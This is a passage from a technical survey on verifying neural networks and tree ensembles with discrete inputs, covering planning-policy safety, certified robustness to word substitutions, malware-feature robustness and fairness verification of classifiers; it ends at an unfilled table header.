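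Otherwise it runs the network on each state of one such sequence. If the network chooses the required action every time, the policy is unsafe. If it chooses another action in some state s, the algorithm compares s with a state w in the same abstract state where the network chooses the required action. For each variable that differs between s and w, it adds a threshold predicate that separates the two values. For example, if v is 2 in s and 5 in w, the new predicate is "v is less than 5". Each round separates at least two states that shared an abstract state, so with finitely many states the algorithm eventually proves the policy safe or finds a real violation.

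The table gives Blocksworld run times in seconds, with the same 12-hour limit. "Cost-aware" policies receive the cost counters as inputs.

| Task | 16 neurons per layer | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 9 | 13 | 82 |
| 6 blocks | 255 | 281 | 5,934 |
| 8 blocks | 29,156 | Timeout | Timeout |
| 4 blocks, cost-aware | 370 | 604 | 25,082 |
| 6 blocks, cost-aware | 2,413 | 1,324 | Timeout |
| 8 blocks, cost-aware | 169 (unsafe) | Timeout | Timeout |

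Across all domains, the method proved 14 of 27 policies safe, found violations in six and timed out on seven. For comparison, Vinzent and colleagues encoded the same networks for nuXmv, a general model checker. It found violations in the same six policies, in three cases faster, but proved none safe. Adding two blocks or doubling the number of neurons can increase run times from minutes to hours.

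Splitting only the inputs that influence the network's decision might give better results. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests this idea. Starting from state w, the algorithm moves a set of variables part of the way towards their values in state s and uses Marabou to check whether the decision can change. It adds no new predicate for variables that cannot change the decision.

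The results were inconclusive. Over ten runs with different random seeds, the standard deviation was often as large as the average run time. On half of the 18 tasks, choosing variables and thresholds at random was within the same order of magnitude as the best strategy. However, splitting at the value in w worked better overall than splitting halfway between s and w. Vinzent and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks are too small to reveal a consistent difference, which is a reason not to draw general rules for splitting from them.

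Another extension handles actions that are unavailable in some states. Many planning systems choose the best-scoring action among those available, and encoding this restriction adds an "or" condition to the query for each action. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024) report in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* that their improvements made verification with the restriction several orders of magnitude faster than a basic implementation, and nearly as fast as verification without it.

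### Replacing the network with trees or logical formulas

The abstraction works with any policy for which a solver can decide the transitions. Jain and colleagues used ensembles of decision trees, which score each action by summing the outputs of many trees. Their solver, Veritas, is specialised for such ensembles.

Integer inputs cause less trouble in a tree ensemble than in a neural network. A tree compares one variable with a threshold at each step, and for an integer v the test v < 2.4 is the same as v < 3. If the user rounds every threshold up to a whole number, the ensemble gives the same output at a fractional point as at that point rounded down. When each input has its own range with integer bounds, rounding down a relaxed counterexample therefore always gives a real one, and no splitting is necessary.

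This argument fails for constraints that combine several inputs. The point x = y = 1.5 satisfies x + y = 3, but rounding both values down gives a sum of 2. Veritas accepts only boxes, so Jain and colleagues encode such a constraint by listing the integer assignments that violate it. For each one, they add a tree that lowers the score of the action under test so much that the action cannot be selected. The list grows exponentially with the number of variables in the constraint, but the constraints in these planning tasks usually contain few variables.

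The tree ensembles were trained to imitate neural policies. Except in one logistics domain, they nearly always chose the same actions as the networks and reached the goal about as often. With one exception, verification was faster for the ensembles, often by orders of magnitude, and it sometimes finished within seconds when verification of the neural policy had timed out after 12 hours. On the ensembles, Veritas was at least ten times as fast as Z3 and the MILP solver Gurobi, except in the smallest Blocksworld tasks, where Gurobi was competitive.

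Jain and colleagues were also the first in this line of work to verify policies with real-valued state variables. In their robot navigation task, the policy receives continuous distance readings and must never drive the robot into an obstacle. For a safe neural policy, verification time stayed constant as the starting distance from the obstacle increased. Their other tasks use bounded integers, so the experiments provide little evidence about networks that receive both integer and continuous inputs.

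*FNNs as Action Policies* examines another alternative in the same planning framework, networks whose hidden neurons represent logical formulas over binary inputs. Training replaces the logical operations with differentiable ones, and a later discretisation step turns the result into rules. Because the inputs are binary, the bounded integers of the planning tasks must be encoded as bits.

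## Bound propagation and abstract domains over sets of codes

Enumeration and input splitting handle discrete values outside the verifier, so they must run it many times. Bound propagation can use the lists of legal codes directly in a single run, with little extra computation.

### Minimising a linear function over lists of codes

Linear bound propagation usually works backwards from the output y. It writes y as a linear expression in the last hidden layer, bounds each ReLU there by a linear function of its argument, and repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function with

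a·x + d ≤ y for every allowed input x.

The verifier then minimises a·x + d over the input set to get a lower bound on y. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, call this minimisation "concretization". Their library, auto_LiRPA, derives the linear bounds automatically for many network architectures and allows different kinds of input set in the concretization step.

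For a box, the verifier takes the lower limit of each input with a positive coefficient and the upper limit of each input with a negative coefficient. A box is still the usual choice. For example, *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) evaluates its final bound over one.

The set of legal inputs is a product C₁ × … × C_m × B of finite code sets and a box, so the linear function splits into separate parts:

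a·x = a₁·c₁ + … + a_m·c_m + a_B·t.

As with additive models, the verifier can minimise each part separately by computing aᵢ·c for every code c in Cᵢ and keeping the smallest value. The work therefore grows with the sum of the sizes of the sets Cᵢ, not their product. If a constraint links two inputs, the verifier can either minimise over both inputs together or ignore the constraint, which is sound but may loosen the bound.

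Suppose a variable has two categories with codes (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the linear lower bound on the output is x₁ + x₂. The bound equals 1 at both codes, so its minimum over them is 1. The smallest box containing both codes is the unit square, which also contains (0, 0), so the minimum over the box is 0. If the property requires an output of at least 0.5, we can prove it by minimizing over the two codes but not by minimizing over the box.

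The list also lets the verifier compute, group by group, the exact range of each first-layer neuron's argument, which leaves fewer ReLUs unstable.

### Where the remaining error comes from

A linear function over the simplex reaches its minimum at a legal code, so minimising over the list of legal codes gives the same value as minimising over the simplex. The same holds for embeddings, with the convex hull of the embedding vectors in place of the simplex. Using the list removes the error caused by the box, and any remaining error comes from the linear bounds on the ReLUs.

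The example network y = |x₁ − x₂| + x₃ + |n − 1.5| + 0.2t has a true minimum of 1.5. Each of its unstable ReLUs has a lower bound αz, with α between 0 and 1. For the two ReLUs in |x₁ − x₂|, these bounds add up to γ(x₁ − x₂), with γ between −1 and 1. The expression γ(x₁ − x₂) + x₃ takes the values γ, −γ and 1 on the three legal codes, so its minimum is at best 0. The lower bound on |n − 1.5| is also at best 0. The verifier can therefore prove only that y is at least 0, even though it minimises over legal codes alone.

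Splitting removes this error. In each of the four cases used earlier to prove y ≥ 1.4, every ReLU is stable, so the linear function is exact and its smallest value over the legal codes is 1.5.

A tighter relaxation whose bounds need to hold only at legal codes can achieve the same result without splitting. With z = n − 1.5, the possible values of z are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. At all four, max(z, 0) is at least 0.5z + 0.25, though not at z = 0. At the same four values, max(−z, 0) is at least −0.5z + 0.25, and adding the two bounds gives |n − 1.5| ≥ 0.5. For the category, the linear formula for neurons fed by a single one-hot group replaces |x₁ − x₂| with x₁ + x₂. The complete lower bound is then x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 0.5 + 0.2t, which has a minimum of 1.5. This method requires knowing the possible values of z, so it suits neurons that depend on only a few discrete inputs.

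Deeper layers need more general methods. Shmuel and Katz (2026) explain in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* that any linear relaxation that bounds each ReLU separately has limited precision. Constraints that cover several ReLUs at once are tighter but take a lot of computation. They added such constraints to Marabou for a small selection of neurons, and it solved 49% more queries with a 17% shorter run time. Their queries concerned images of handwritten digits, so the benefit for discrete inputs is unknown.

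### Word substitution

Bounds over code sets are most developed for text. A sentence can be treated as a sequence of categorical inputs, one for each word position, with the word's embedding as the code. In a robustness query, each word has a short list of similar words that may replace it, and the goal is to determine whether any combination of replacements changes the classifier's label. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly and for which it is proven that no allowed combination of replacements changes the label.

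In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues let every word in a text change at once. Each word had up to eight possible replacements, and a language model ruled out those that made the text implausible. The IMDB film reviews had a median of 10³¹ allowed variants, too many to enumerate, so the researchers enclosed the vectors of each word and its replacements in the smallest possible box and propagated intervals through the network.

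They reduced the error from the boxes by passing each word's fixed, pre-trained vector through a small trainable layer before forming the box. Because this layer treats each word separately, they could compute its output exactly for every word on the list. Training also adjusted the layer so that a box fitted the vectors of similar words closely. Without the layer, or with the boxes placed before it, no convolutional network exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the development data.

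Jia and colleagues trained their networks to minimise a mixture of the ordinary loss and the interval upper bound on the worst-case loss. The table shows their results for convolutional networks on 1,000 film reviews. The attack searches for harmful replacements but can miss some, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two columns.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
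| Standard | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly altered copies of the training texts | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With the interval bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |

On a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the best certified accuracy was 72.7%. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took over three hours. However, accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%. The intervals also proved almost nothing about networks trained in other ways, which limits their use for checking a network that somebody else has trained.

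Giving all similar words the same code would be simpler and would ensure that replacing one with another never changed the output. However, Jia and colleagues found that this would put 19,122 of their 50,000 words into one group, because chains of similar words connect "good" to "bad" and "excellent" to "terrible".

### Limiting the number of changed words

Many queries allow only a few words or characters to change. Separate boxes can't express such a limit, because together they also contain the text in which every word has changed.

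Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, started from the original sentence and all sentences that differ from it by one substitution. To allow up to q substitutions, they moved each altered sentence q times as far from the original and took the convex hull of the resulting points. The hull contains every sentence with q substitutions at different positions, because such a sentence is the average of q of the moved points. They evaluated the first layer at each corner of the hull to get exact ranges for its neurons, and used ordinary intervals in later layers.

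The experiments included an exhaustive check of every variant, which shows how misleading attacks can be as a measure of robustness. The table gives accuracies for a character-level classifier of film-review sentences with up to three typing errors, each replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. A sentence could have up to 1,436,026 variants.

| Training | No errors | Under the HotFlip attack | Over all variants |
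|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| On examples found by the attack | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| With the interval bound | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Training against the attack made the network appear almost as robust as the one trained with bounds, but the exhaustive check found harmful errors that the attack missed. The difference was much smaller for synonym replacements, which produced at most 5,136 variants (74.6% for training against the attack and 76.5% for training with bounds). Huang and colleagues used only shallow networks and expected the intervals to become looser with depth.

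The moved points are not real sentences, so the convex set is larger than necessary. auto_LiRPA instead minimises the final linear function exactly over all texts with at most q changed words. Let aᵢ be the coefficients for word i, e(wᵢ) the embedding of the original word, and G(i, j) the smallest contribution of the first i words when j of them have changed, including the constant d. Then

G(i, j) = min{ G(i − 1, j) + aᵢ·e(wᵢ), G(i − 1, j − 1) + min aᵢ·e(w′) },

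where w′ ranges over the replacements for word i. The first option keeps the word and the second changes it. The final bound is the smallest G(L, j) for a text of L words and any j up to q. This is dynamic programming, in which a table of smaller results replaces a search through all combinations.

For a single output, the calculation finds how much each word can lower the linear function and adds the q largest reductions. Suppose five words can lower it by 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and the function's value for the original text is 0.9. The property requires the output to stay above 0, and at most two words may change.

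| Input set for the linear function | Largest reduction | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Every word may change | 1.3 | −0.4 |
| Convex set with points moved twice as far | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| At most two words may change | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Only the exact calculation proves the property. The same method works for tabular data. The earlier query, which lets up to two of eight categorical inputs differ from a person's record, covers 2,341 combinations, but the verifier needs to evaluate only 80 codes.

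Xu and colleagues tested the method on models that classify sentences from film reviews, including a Transformer, the architecture used in most current language models. The table shows the Transformer's verified accuracy when one word, or up to six, could change. Training with bounds also allowed six word changes.

| Training | Bounds | No changes | One word | Up to six words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
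| Normal | Intervals | 82.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Normal | Linear | 82.0% | 65.0% | 38.7% |
| With bounds | Intervals | 78.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| With bounds | Intervals inside the network, linear for the output | 78.5% | 77.4% | 77.4% |

The interval results are the same for any number of changed words, which is expected if each word has its own box. The linear bounds helped most on the normally trained Transformer, where they verified most sentences for a single change. They failed completely on a normally trained LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word. After training with bounds, the advantage of linear bounds was under one percentage point for the Transformer, and for the LSTM it was smaller than the variation between training runs.

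### Text certificates since 2020

Interval propagation has remained hard to apply to deep networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that it gave no usable result for BERT, a deeper pre-trained language model, because the intervals grew exponentially from layer to layer. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) still describes interval methods as difficult to scale to large models.

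Boxes also fail when the lists of replacements are long. If any character may replace any other, the box around the embeddings at each position contains the whole alphabet. The boxes together cover every text of that length, even when only one change is allowed, as Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) point out in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. A box has a fixed number of dimensions, so it can't represent inserted or deleted characters.

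Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoided boxes by calculating a number G such that inserting, deleting or replacing one character changes the gap between two class scores by at most G. If the gap is 2.5G, two edits cannot change which class scores higher. G is a product of one factor per layer. The embedding layer's factor is the larger of two values, the largest norm of any character's embedding and the largest distance between two embeddings, so computing it only requires searching a finite list.

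On news articles, this method certified 38.80% of examples for one edit and 13.93% for two. Huang and colleagues reached 87.1% on the same dataset for two typing errors, but considered only neighbouring-key errors, not insertions or deletions. The newer method covers a much larger set of changes and was at least 10,000 times faster than earlier approaches, though only for convolutional networks.

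Other recent work bounds the network's derivatives. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) limits the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the embeddings, and Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add limits on the second derivatives. If M and T are these limits for one output F, and v is the change in the embeddings, their guarantee is

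|F(x + v) − F(x)| ≤ Σ Mⱼ|vⱼ| + ½ Σ Tⱼₖ|vⱼ||vₖ|.

They report 90.7% certified accuracy on a dataset of Yahoo questions, about 23.4% better than with first derivatives alone. The inequality itself cannot explain this improvement, because if M limits the first derivatives throughout a convex region, the first sum is already a valid bound there, and adding the second can only loosen it. The gain more likely comes from training, which penalises large values of both M and T. Bouri and colleagues derive their limits only for LSTMs and convolutional networks.

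For large language models, researchers mostly use randomised smoothing, which certifies a modified classifier. This smoothed classifier makes many random changes to a text, such as hiding words or replacing them with synonyms, runs the original model on each version and returns the most common label. Suppose it hides each word with probability β. If an attacker changes d words, it hides all of them with probability β^d, and the model then receives the same input as it would without the attack. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* shows that the winning label's share of the votes can therefore fall by at most 1 − β^d. With β = 0.9 and two changed words, the share can fall by at most 19 percentage points, so a 75% share stays above 50%. The method needs no access to the model's weights, and *CluCERT* (2025) applies it to large language models under synonym replacement.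 However, the vote shares are estimates from random samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability, and it does not cover the original model. Smoothing can also reduce accuracy. In one comparison in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, the smoothing method SAFER lowered accuracy on unaltered texts from 96% to 82%.

### The one-hot abstract domain for decision trees

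For decision trees, a similar representation of the inputs can give exact results over one-hot codes. Silva, an analyser for tree ensembles, uses abstract interpretation, which runs a program on whole sets of inputs at once. An abstract domain is the family of sets that the analyser can represent, such as all boxes.

For each leaf of a tree, Silva checks whether some input in the given set can satisfy all the conditions on the path from the root. The labels of the reachable leaves are the possible outputs. This check is exact when the set is a box and the conditions have the form xᵢ ≤ c, because each condition only shortens the interval of one input. For an ensemble, Silva places each tree below the leaves of the previous one and searches the combined tree for two inputs with different labels.

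One-hot inputs destroy this exactness. In the earlier example of two trees, one tests x₁ ≤ 0.5 and the other x₂ ≤ 0.5, and Silva reports their disagreement at the illegal point (0, 0) as a change of label. Ranzato and colleagues therefore added two constraints for each one-hot group:

- every entry is 0 or 1;
- the entries sum to 1.

Both are necessary, because the first alone still allows (0, 0) and the second alone allows (0.5, 0.5), where both tests succeed and the trees disagree in the same way.

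With both constraints, the analyser can represent a group by the set of categories that are still possible. A test that requires xⱼ = 0 removes category j, and one that requires xⱼ = 1 removes all the others. A leaf is reachable exactly when every group has at least one category left and every numerical interval is non-empty. Silva is then complete again if the domain can represent the queried input set exactly and the analysis finishes within its time limit.

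The additional constraints add little computation time in practice. Ranzato and colleagues analysed random forests with up to about 2.6 million leaves for five datasets. Checking whether a change in sensitive categories, such as race or gender, could alter a person's classification took at most 1.4 milliseconds on average. Queries involving numerical changes were the slowest, taking about two seconds per example on a dataset of crime statistics.

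Only part of this approach works for neural networks. A network verifier can also store the set of possible categories for each group, use it to calculate exact ranges for the first layer, and split it into smaller sets. But a neuron adds the effects of many inputs, so the condition z ≥ 0 usually can't be expressed as a separate set of allowed categories for each input.

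## Fairness and robustness of classifiers on tabular data

Ranzato and colleagues checked random forests for fairness by testing, one person at a time, whether changing that person's race or gender could alter the classification. A lender who wants a guarantee for every future applicant needs a broader query, in which the verifier also searches over all possible applicants. Such a query compares two people, so the verifier must analyze two runs of the same network.

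### Two people and two copies of the network

The global fairness query is whether the network can classify two people differently when they differ in a protected category, such as gender, but match in every other category and differ at most slightly in their numerical features. Kresse and colleagues call the corresponding property a "2-safety hyperproperty" because a counterexample consists of two runs instead of one.

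To use an ordinary verifier, the user places two copies of the network side by side, with the same weights. Suppose the network accepts an applicant when its score f is at least 0. Let s be the one-hot group for the protected category, c the other one-hot groups, n an integer input and t a continuous one. The constraints are:

- s and s′ are one-hot codes with sⱼ + s′ⱼ ≤ 1 for every category j, so they differ;
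- c and c′ are one-hot codes with c = c′;
- n and n′ are whole numbers from a to b with −ε ≤ n − n′ ≤ ε;
- t and t′ lie in their usual interval with −δ ≤ t − t′ ≤ δ;
- f(x) ≥ 0 and f(x′) < 0.

The opposite outcome needs no separate query, because exchanging x and x′ leaves the other constraints unchanged.

MILP and SMT solvers can handle these constraints directly, but a box cannot link two inputs. For a verifier that accepts only boxes, the user therefore feeds a single group c to both copies. For the integer, the inputs are n and a difference d between −ε and ε, and the second copy receives n + d. Two extra ReLUs keep this sum within the legal range:

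n′ = a + max(n + d − a, 0) − max(n + d − b, 0).

Clipping n + d to the range never moves it further from n, because n lies in the range. The same construction works for t. If ε and δ are both 0, the user can also drop the requirement that s and s′ differ, since two identical people always receive the same score.

The pair of copies has twice as many ReLUs as the original network. If N of them are unstable in each copy, the number of possible phase combinations grows from 2^N to 2^(2N). Interval propagation also works poorly on pairs because it doesn't account for what the copies have in common. If each score lies between 1.5 and 2.7, it can only bound the difference between −1.2 and 1.2, even when the two people are identical. Linear bounds on the shared inputs cancel exactly if all ReLUs are stable, but usually not if some are unstable.

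The number of discrete cases also grows. If the inputs are a protected category with two values, another category with nine and an integer with 99, one person can have 1,782 combinations of values, and there are 1,782 ordered pairs of people who differ only in the protected category. Allowing the two people's integers to differ by up to 5 raises the number of pairs to 19,062. With no link between the two people, it would be about 3.2 million. The constraints linking the two people, x and x′, therefore affect the speed of verification as well as the meaning of the property being verified.

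### Discrimination that exists only in the relaxation

Suppose the earlier example network, y = |x₁ − x₂| + x₃ + |n − 1.5| + 0.2t, is a small credit model that accepts applicants with y ≥ 2, and that (x₁, x₂, x₃) encodes the protected category. For every legal code, |x₁ − x₂| + x₃ equals 1, so the category never affects the decision, and the model is fair with ε = δ = 0.

The relaxed query is nevertheless satisfiable. If both applicants have n = 0 and t = 0, an applicant in the third category gets y = 2.5 and is accepted, while the mixture (1/2, 1/2, 0) gets y = 1.5 and is refused. A user who didn't check the codes would wrongly conclude that the model discriminates. Requiring the categories to differ does not prevent this, since the relaxed version of sⱼ + s′ⱼ ≤ 1 even allows both applicants to be the same mixture (1/2, 1/2, 0).

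When there are several protected attributes, Kresse and colleagues' definition requires all of them to differ between the two people compared. If gender and ethnicity are both protected, a pair who differ only in gender is therefore not a counterexample, even if the network treats them differently. A separate query for each attribute covers such pairs, as does a single query that allows any of the protected attributes to differ.

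### Why numerical differences require a confidence threshold

Allowing the numerical features to differ makes the basic query satisfiable for almost every useful classifier. Suppose that in category A the decision changes between n = 1 and n = 2, with everything else fixed. The decision for a person in category B with n = 1 must differ from at least one of those two decisions, and both comparisons are allowed if ε is at least 1. Any classifier whose decision ever depends on a single step in n therefore fails. The same argument applies to a continuous feature and any δ above 0, because two people on either side of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily similar.

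The credit model accepts applicants with n = 0 and refuses those with n = 1. With ε = 1, a verifier can report two applicants from different categories as a counterexample, even though the category did not affect the decision. The user can detect this by giving both applicants the same category and running the network again.

Athavale and colleagues (2024) addressed the problem by requiring agreement only when the network is confident about the first person. Kresse and colleagues adopted the same idea:

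if x and x′ are similar and conf(f(x)) > κ, then f(x) = f(x′).

Here conf is a measure of confidence and κ is a threshold. A binary search can find the smallest κ for which the property holds, up to a chosen precision. The result is a number instead of a yes or no, and a lower κ means a stronger guarantee. But the property also holds trivially if no input can reach a confidence above κ, so Kresse and colleagues check whether some legal input reaches the threshold they find.

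### Tools for pairwise fairness

Athavale and colleagues verified conventional networks with an SMT-based method. They measured confidence with softmax, a function that uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. Linear constraints cannot express softmax exactly, so the method approximates it. According to Kresse and colleagues, this approximation can produce spurious counterexamples, and its error grows with the number of classes. Excluding illegal codes would not remove these counterexamples, because they come from the softmax approximation at the output. Athavale and colleagues reported times below 60 seconds for most queries, but some runs took minutes when Kresse and colleagues tried to reproduce the results. Kresse and colleagues could not explain the difference and left run times out of their comparison.

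Fairify, a tool by Biswas and Rajan (2023), handles two classes and has no confidence threshold. Kresse and colleagues state that a direct SMT encoding could verify only one of its networks within three days, so the tool removes neurons before solving. Some removal rules are sound, but others are heuristic and may change the network's behaviour. Kresse and colleagues also report that Fairify's published experiments contain violations and timeouts but no proofs of fairness. They developed a competing method, but the pattern they describe is plausible because, without a confidence threshold, a single pair of people anywhere in the input space, however unusual, is enough for a violation.

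Urban and colleagues' Libra (2020), like Fairify, considers pairs of people from the whole input space, while Ruoss and colleagues (2020) consider people similar to a given individual. Such a local query fixes most of the discrete values in advance, so there are far fewer cases to check.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, criticise the property itself because, when ε and δ are 0, a developer can satisfy it by withholding the protected category from the network. The two copies then receive identical inputs and always agree. Other inputs may still be closely related to the protected category, so withholding it doesn't ensure fair treatment.

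### Malware features

A robustness query for a malware classifier checks whether an attacker can change a known file's features so that the network labels it harmless. Because the file is known, the encoding needs only one copy of the network. Most of the constraints concern discrete features, which made up all but five of the 2,381 features in Robinette and colleagues' classifiers.

A useful query has to distinguish changes an attacker can make from changes that are merely small. A 0/1 variable indicates whether a file has a debug section, and the query can fix it or leave it free. The machine type is a category and should stay fixed if changing it would stop the program from running. If byte frequencies are expressed as shares, they must sum to 1, so increasing one means decreasing others. A box that lets every feature vary by ε ignores this constraint and also allows fractional values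 for the debug-section variable.

There are too many features to enumerate every combination of values unless the query limits how many features may change. If each of the 2,376 non-continuous features had just one alternative value, allowing up to one change would give 2,377 cases, and allowing up to two would give about 2.8 million. The dynamic programming method for word substitutions suits such a limit well because its work grows with the number of alternatives rather than the number of combinations.

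Even a vector of legal codes may not correspond to any working program, because features computed from the same names or sections must be consistent, and these dependencies are hard to write as linear constraints. A proof over all legal codes still covers every real file within the limits. A counterexample shows a weakness in the network, but showing that an attacker could exploit it requires building a file with those features.

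### Comparing acceptance rates

Boetius and colleagues verify statements about probabilities instead of pairs. One of these is demographic parity, which compares the acceptance rates of two groups:

P(accepted | disadvantaged group) / P(accepted | advantaged group) ≥ γ.

A common choice for γ is 0.8. The probabilities depend on a distribution of the inputs, which the user must supply.

The credit model can satisfy the pairwise property and still fail demographic parity. It ignores the protected category and accepts only people with n = 0 or n = 3, so it passes the pairwise test with ε = δ = 0. If 40% of the disadvantaged group and 60% of the advantaged group have these values, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.67, below the demographic parity threshold of γ = 0.8.

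Boetius and colleagues verify parity by computing guaranteed lower and upper bounds on each probability involved.

1. Start with one box that contains all inputs, and with the bounds 0 ≤ p ≤ 1.
2. Select the boxes that have the highest probability under the input distribution.
3. Use linear bound propagation to bound the network's output over each selected box.
4. If the outcome occurs everywhere in a box, add the box's probability to the lower bound on p. If it occurs nowhere in the box, subtract that probability from the upper bound.
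5. Split the remaining boxes and return to step 2.

Because the boxes do not overlap, their probabilities add. The bounds are valid whenever the user stops the search. On one of the ACAS Xu networks, the algorithm took an hour to show that between 1.12% and 1.75% of the inputs in one region violate a safety property. An exact method had needed almost nine hours on faster hardware to compute the percentage, which is 1.43%.

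Parity depends on four probabilities: each group's share of all applicants, and the share of all applicants who are both in that group and accepted. Suppose each group makes up half of all applicants, and the algorithm has shown that between 20% and 22% of all applicants are both disadvantaged and accepted, and between 30% and 32% are both advantaged and accepted. Because the groups are the same size, the ratio of the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate to the advantaged group's lies between 20/32 = 0.625 and 22/30 ≈ 0.733. These bounds are enough to disprove parity for γ = 0.8, even though the algorithm hasn't computed the exact acceptance probabilities.

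### Splitting categories and integers by probability

How the algorithm splits a box depends on the type of input. It halves the range of a bounded continuous input. It does the same for an integer but rounds the new limits inwards, so the range from 0 to 3 becomes 0 to 1 and 2 to 3. If the midpoint is a whole number, only one half may include it, since otherwise its probability would be counted twice. For a one-hot group, the algorithm chooses one category and creates one box that fixes the group to that category and another that sets that category's entry to 0 and leaves the remaining entries free.

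Isolating one value of an integer variable with 99 values takes at most seven halvings. A categorical variable with nine categories can need nine splits, because each split removes only one category. The last split leaves a box in which every entry is 0. This box represents no category, so it has probability 0 and the algorithm discards it.

Illegal codes have a milder effect here than in an ordinary relaxed query. All the probability is on legal codes, so illegal points cannot make the bounds on p wrong. They only prevent the algorithm from deciding a box early.

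In the credit model with n = 0, for example, every legal input scores at least 2.5 and is accepted, but over the whole one-hot box the score can be as low as 1.5, as it is at (0, 0, 0). Splitting on category 1 settles the case where the input is in that category, but the box for the other case still contains (0, 0, 0), so the algorithm must also separate categories 2 and 3. If the bounds used the fact that the entries sum to 1, splitting on category 1 alone would be enough.

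Boetius and colleagues prove that the algorithm eventually decides every query under mild conditions, such as the ratio not being exactly γ. Their proof does not cover the splitting rule that worked best in their experiments. However, a variant that regularly splits the longest side of the box satisfies the conditions and performed similarly. If all inputs are categories or bounded integers, the search must end under any rule, because a finite set of values can be split only finitely many times. The implementation does not account for floating-point errors when it adds up probabilities.

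### Results on fairness benchmarks

Boetius and colleagues first compared their algorithm with FairSquare, an older tool that refines its boxes with an SMT solver. The benchmark has 18 queries about income classifiers with only one or two hidden neurons. With a limit of 15 minutes, FairSquare decided 14 queries and the new algorithm decided all 18. On the queries that both decided, the median time was 44 seconds for FairSquare and 4 seconds for the new algorithm.

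All 18 verdicts were "fair" for γ = 0.85, but the input distributions included impossible people, some with negative ages. When Boetius and colleagues restricted the distributions to realistic values, three verdicts changed to "unfair" and one query timed out. The value of a parity proof therefore depends on how realistic its input distribution is. None of these networks receives sex as an input, so they would all pass the pairwise test that changes only sex, yet some fail to give men and women similar acceptance rates.

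In MiniACSIncome, a harder benchmark, networks use US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The first of its eight versions has sex as the only input, and each later version adds one variable, in the order class of worker, education, weekly working hours, marital status, race, relationship and age. Class of worker has nine categories, but Boetius and colleagues count only 16 combinations of it with sex, which implies that the networks receive eight of the nine. Each network in the table has one hidden layer of ten neurons.

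| Variables | Positions in the network's input | Combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 16 s |
| 2 | 10 | 16 | 41 s |
| 3 | 34 | 382 | 121 s |
| 4 | 35 | 38,000 | 219 s |
| 5 | 40 | 190,000 | 367 s |
| 6 | 49 | 1.7 million | 675 s |
| 7 | 67 | 31 million | 1,314 s |
| 8 | 68 | 2.4 billion | Over 1 hour |

From three to seven variables, the number of combinations grows by a factor of about 80,000 and the time by a factor of 11. All the inputs are discrete, so enumeration can also compute the exact acceptance rates. Enumeration was faster for up to three variables, where the computer could evaluate every combination in one batch, but slower for four or more.

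The algorithm could reach a verdict on seven networks and found all of them unfair, so the benchmark doesn't show how long proving fairness would take at this scale. Running time also depends on how close the ratio is to γ, since a ratio near γ requires tighter bounds. The researchers used a ten-year-old desktop processor without a graphics card, and current hardware should be considerably faster.

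With four variables, network size hardly affected the run time for networks with up to 10,000 neurons in one layer or ten layers of ten neurons. However, the larger networks were no more accurate than the small ones and probably had equally simple decision boundaries, so the result may not hold for data on which a large network learns a more complicated one.

Boetius and colleagues fitted the input distribution to the networks' training data. They advise against this in practice and recommend that experts construct the distribution. An auditor could also choose a distribution to expose unfair behaviour.

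### Turning every input into bits

Kresse and colleagues avoided real-valued inputs by giving their logic gate networks only thermometer and one-hot codes. Each gate takes two bits and computes one of the 16 possible Boolean functions of them, such as "and" or "exclusive or". The connections are random and stay fixed. During training, each gate uses a continuous mixture of the 16 functions, and in the finished network it keeps only one.

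A SAT solver, which decides whether a Boolean formula can be true, can represent such a network exactly. A gate with inputs a and b needs one new variable for its output and at most four clauses, one for each combination of a and b. The complete fairness formula contains:

- two copies of the network;
- the well-formedness constraint for each person, which excludes illegal codes;
- a proximity constraint for each numerical feature, which allows the two thermometer codes to differ in at most ε bits;
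- equality constraints for the unprotected categories and inequality constraints for the protected ones;
- the conditions that the first decision has a confidence above κ and that the two decisions differ.

The formula has no relaxation, so every satisfying assignment describes two legal people whom the network really treats differently.

The network's last layer has a block of output bits for each class, and the network predicts the class whose block has the most 1s. Confidence is that block's share of all the 1s. If two blocks contain 90 and 30 ones, the confidence is 0.75. To compare counts, Kresse and colleagues add a circuit that sorts the bits in each block. A sorted block is a thermometer code for the number of 1s, so the solver can compare two classes bit by bit. This confidence measure needs no exponentials and works for any number of classes.

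They trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates, using five random seeds per size. For each network, they searched for the smallest safe κ with respect to gender and ethnicity, with ε = 0 and an eight-hour time limit. The table shows the datasets and layer sizes for which the search finished.

| Dataset | Records | Categorical / numerical features | Classes | Layer sizes solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
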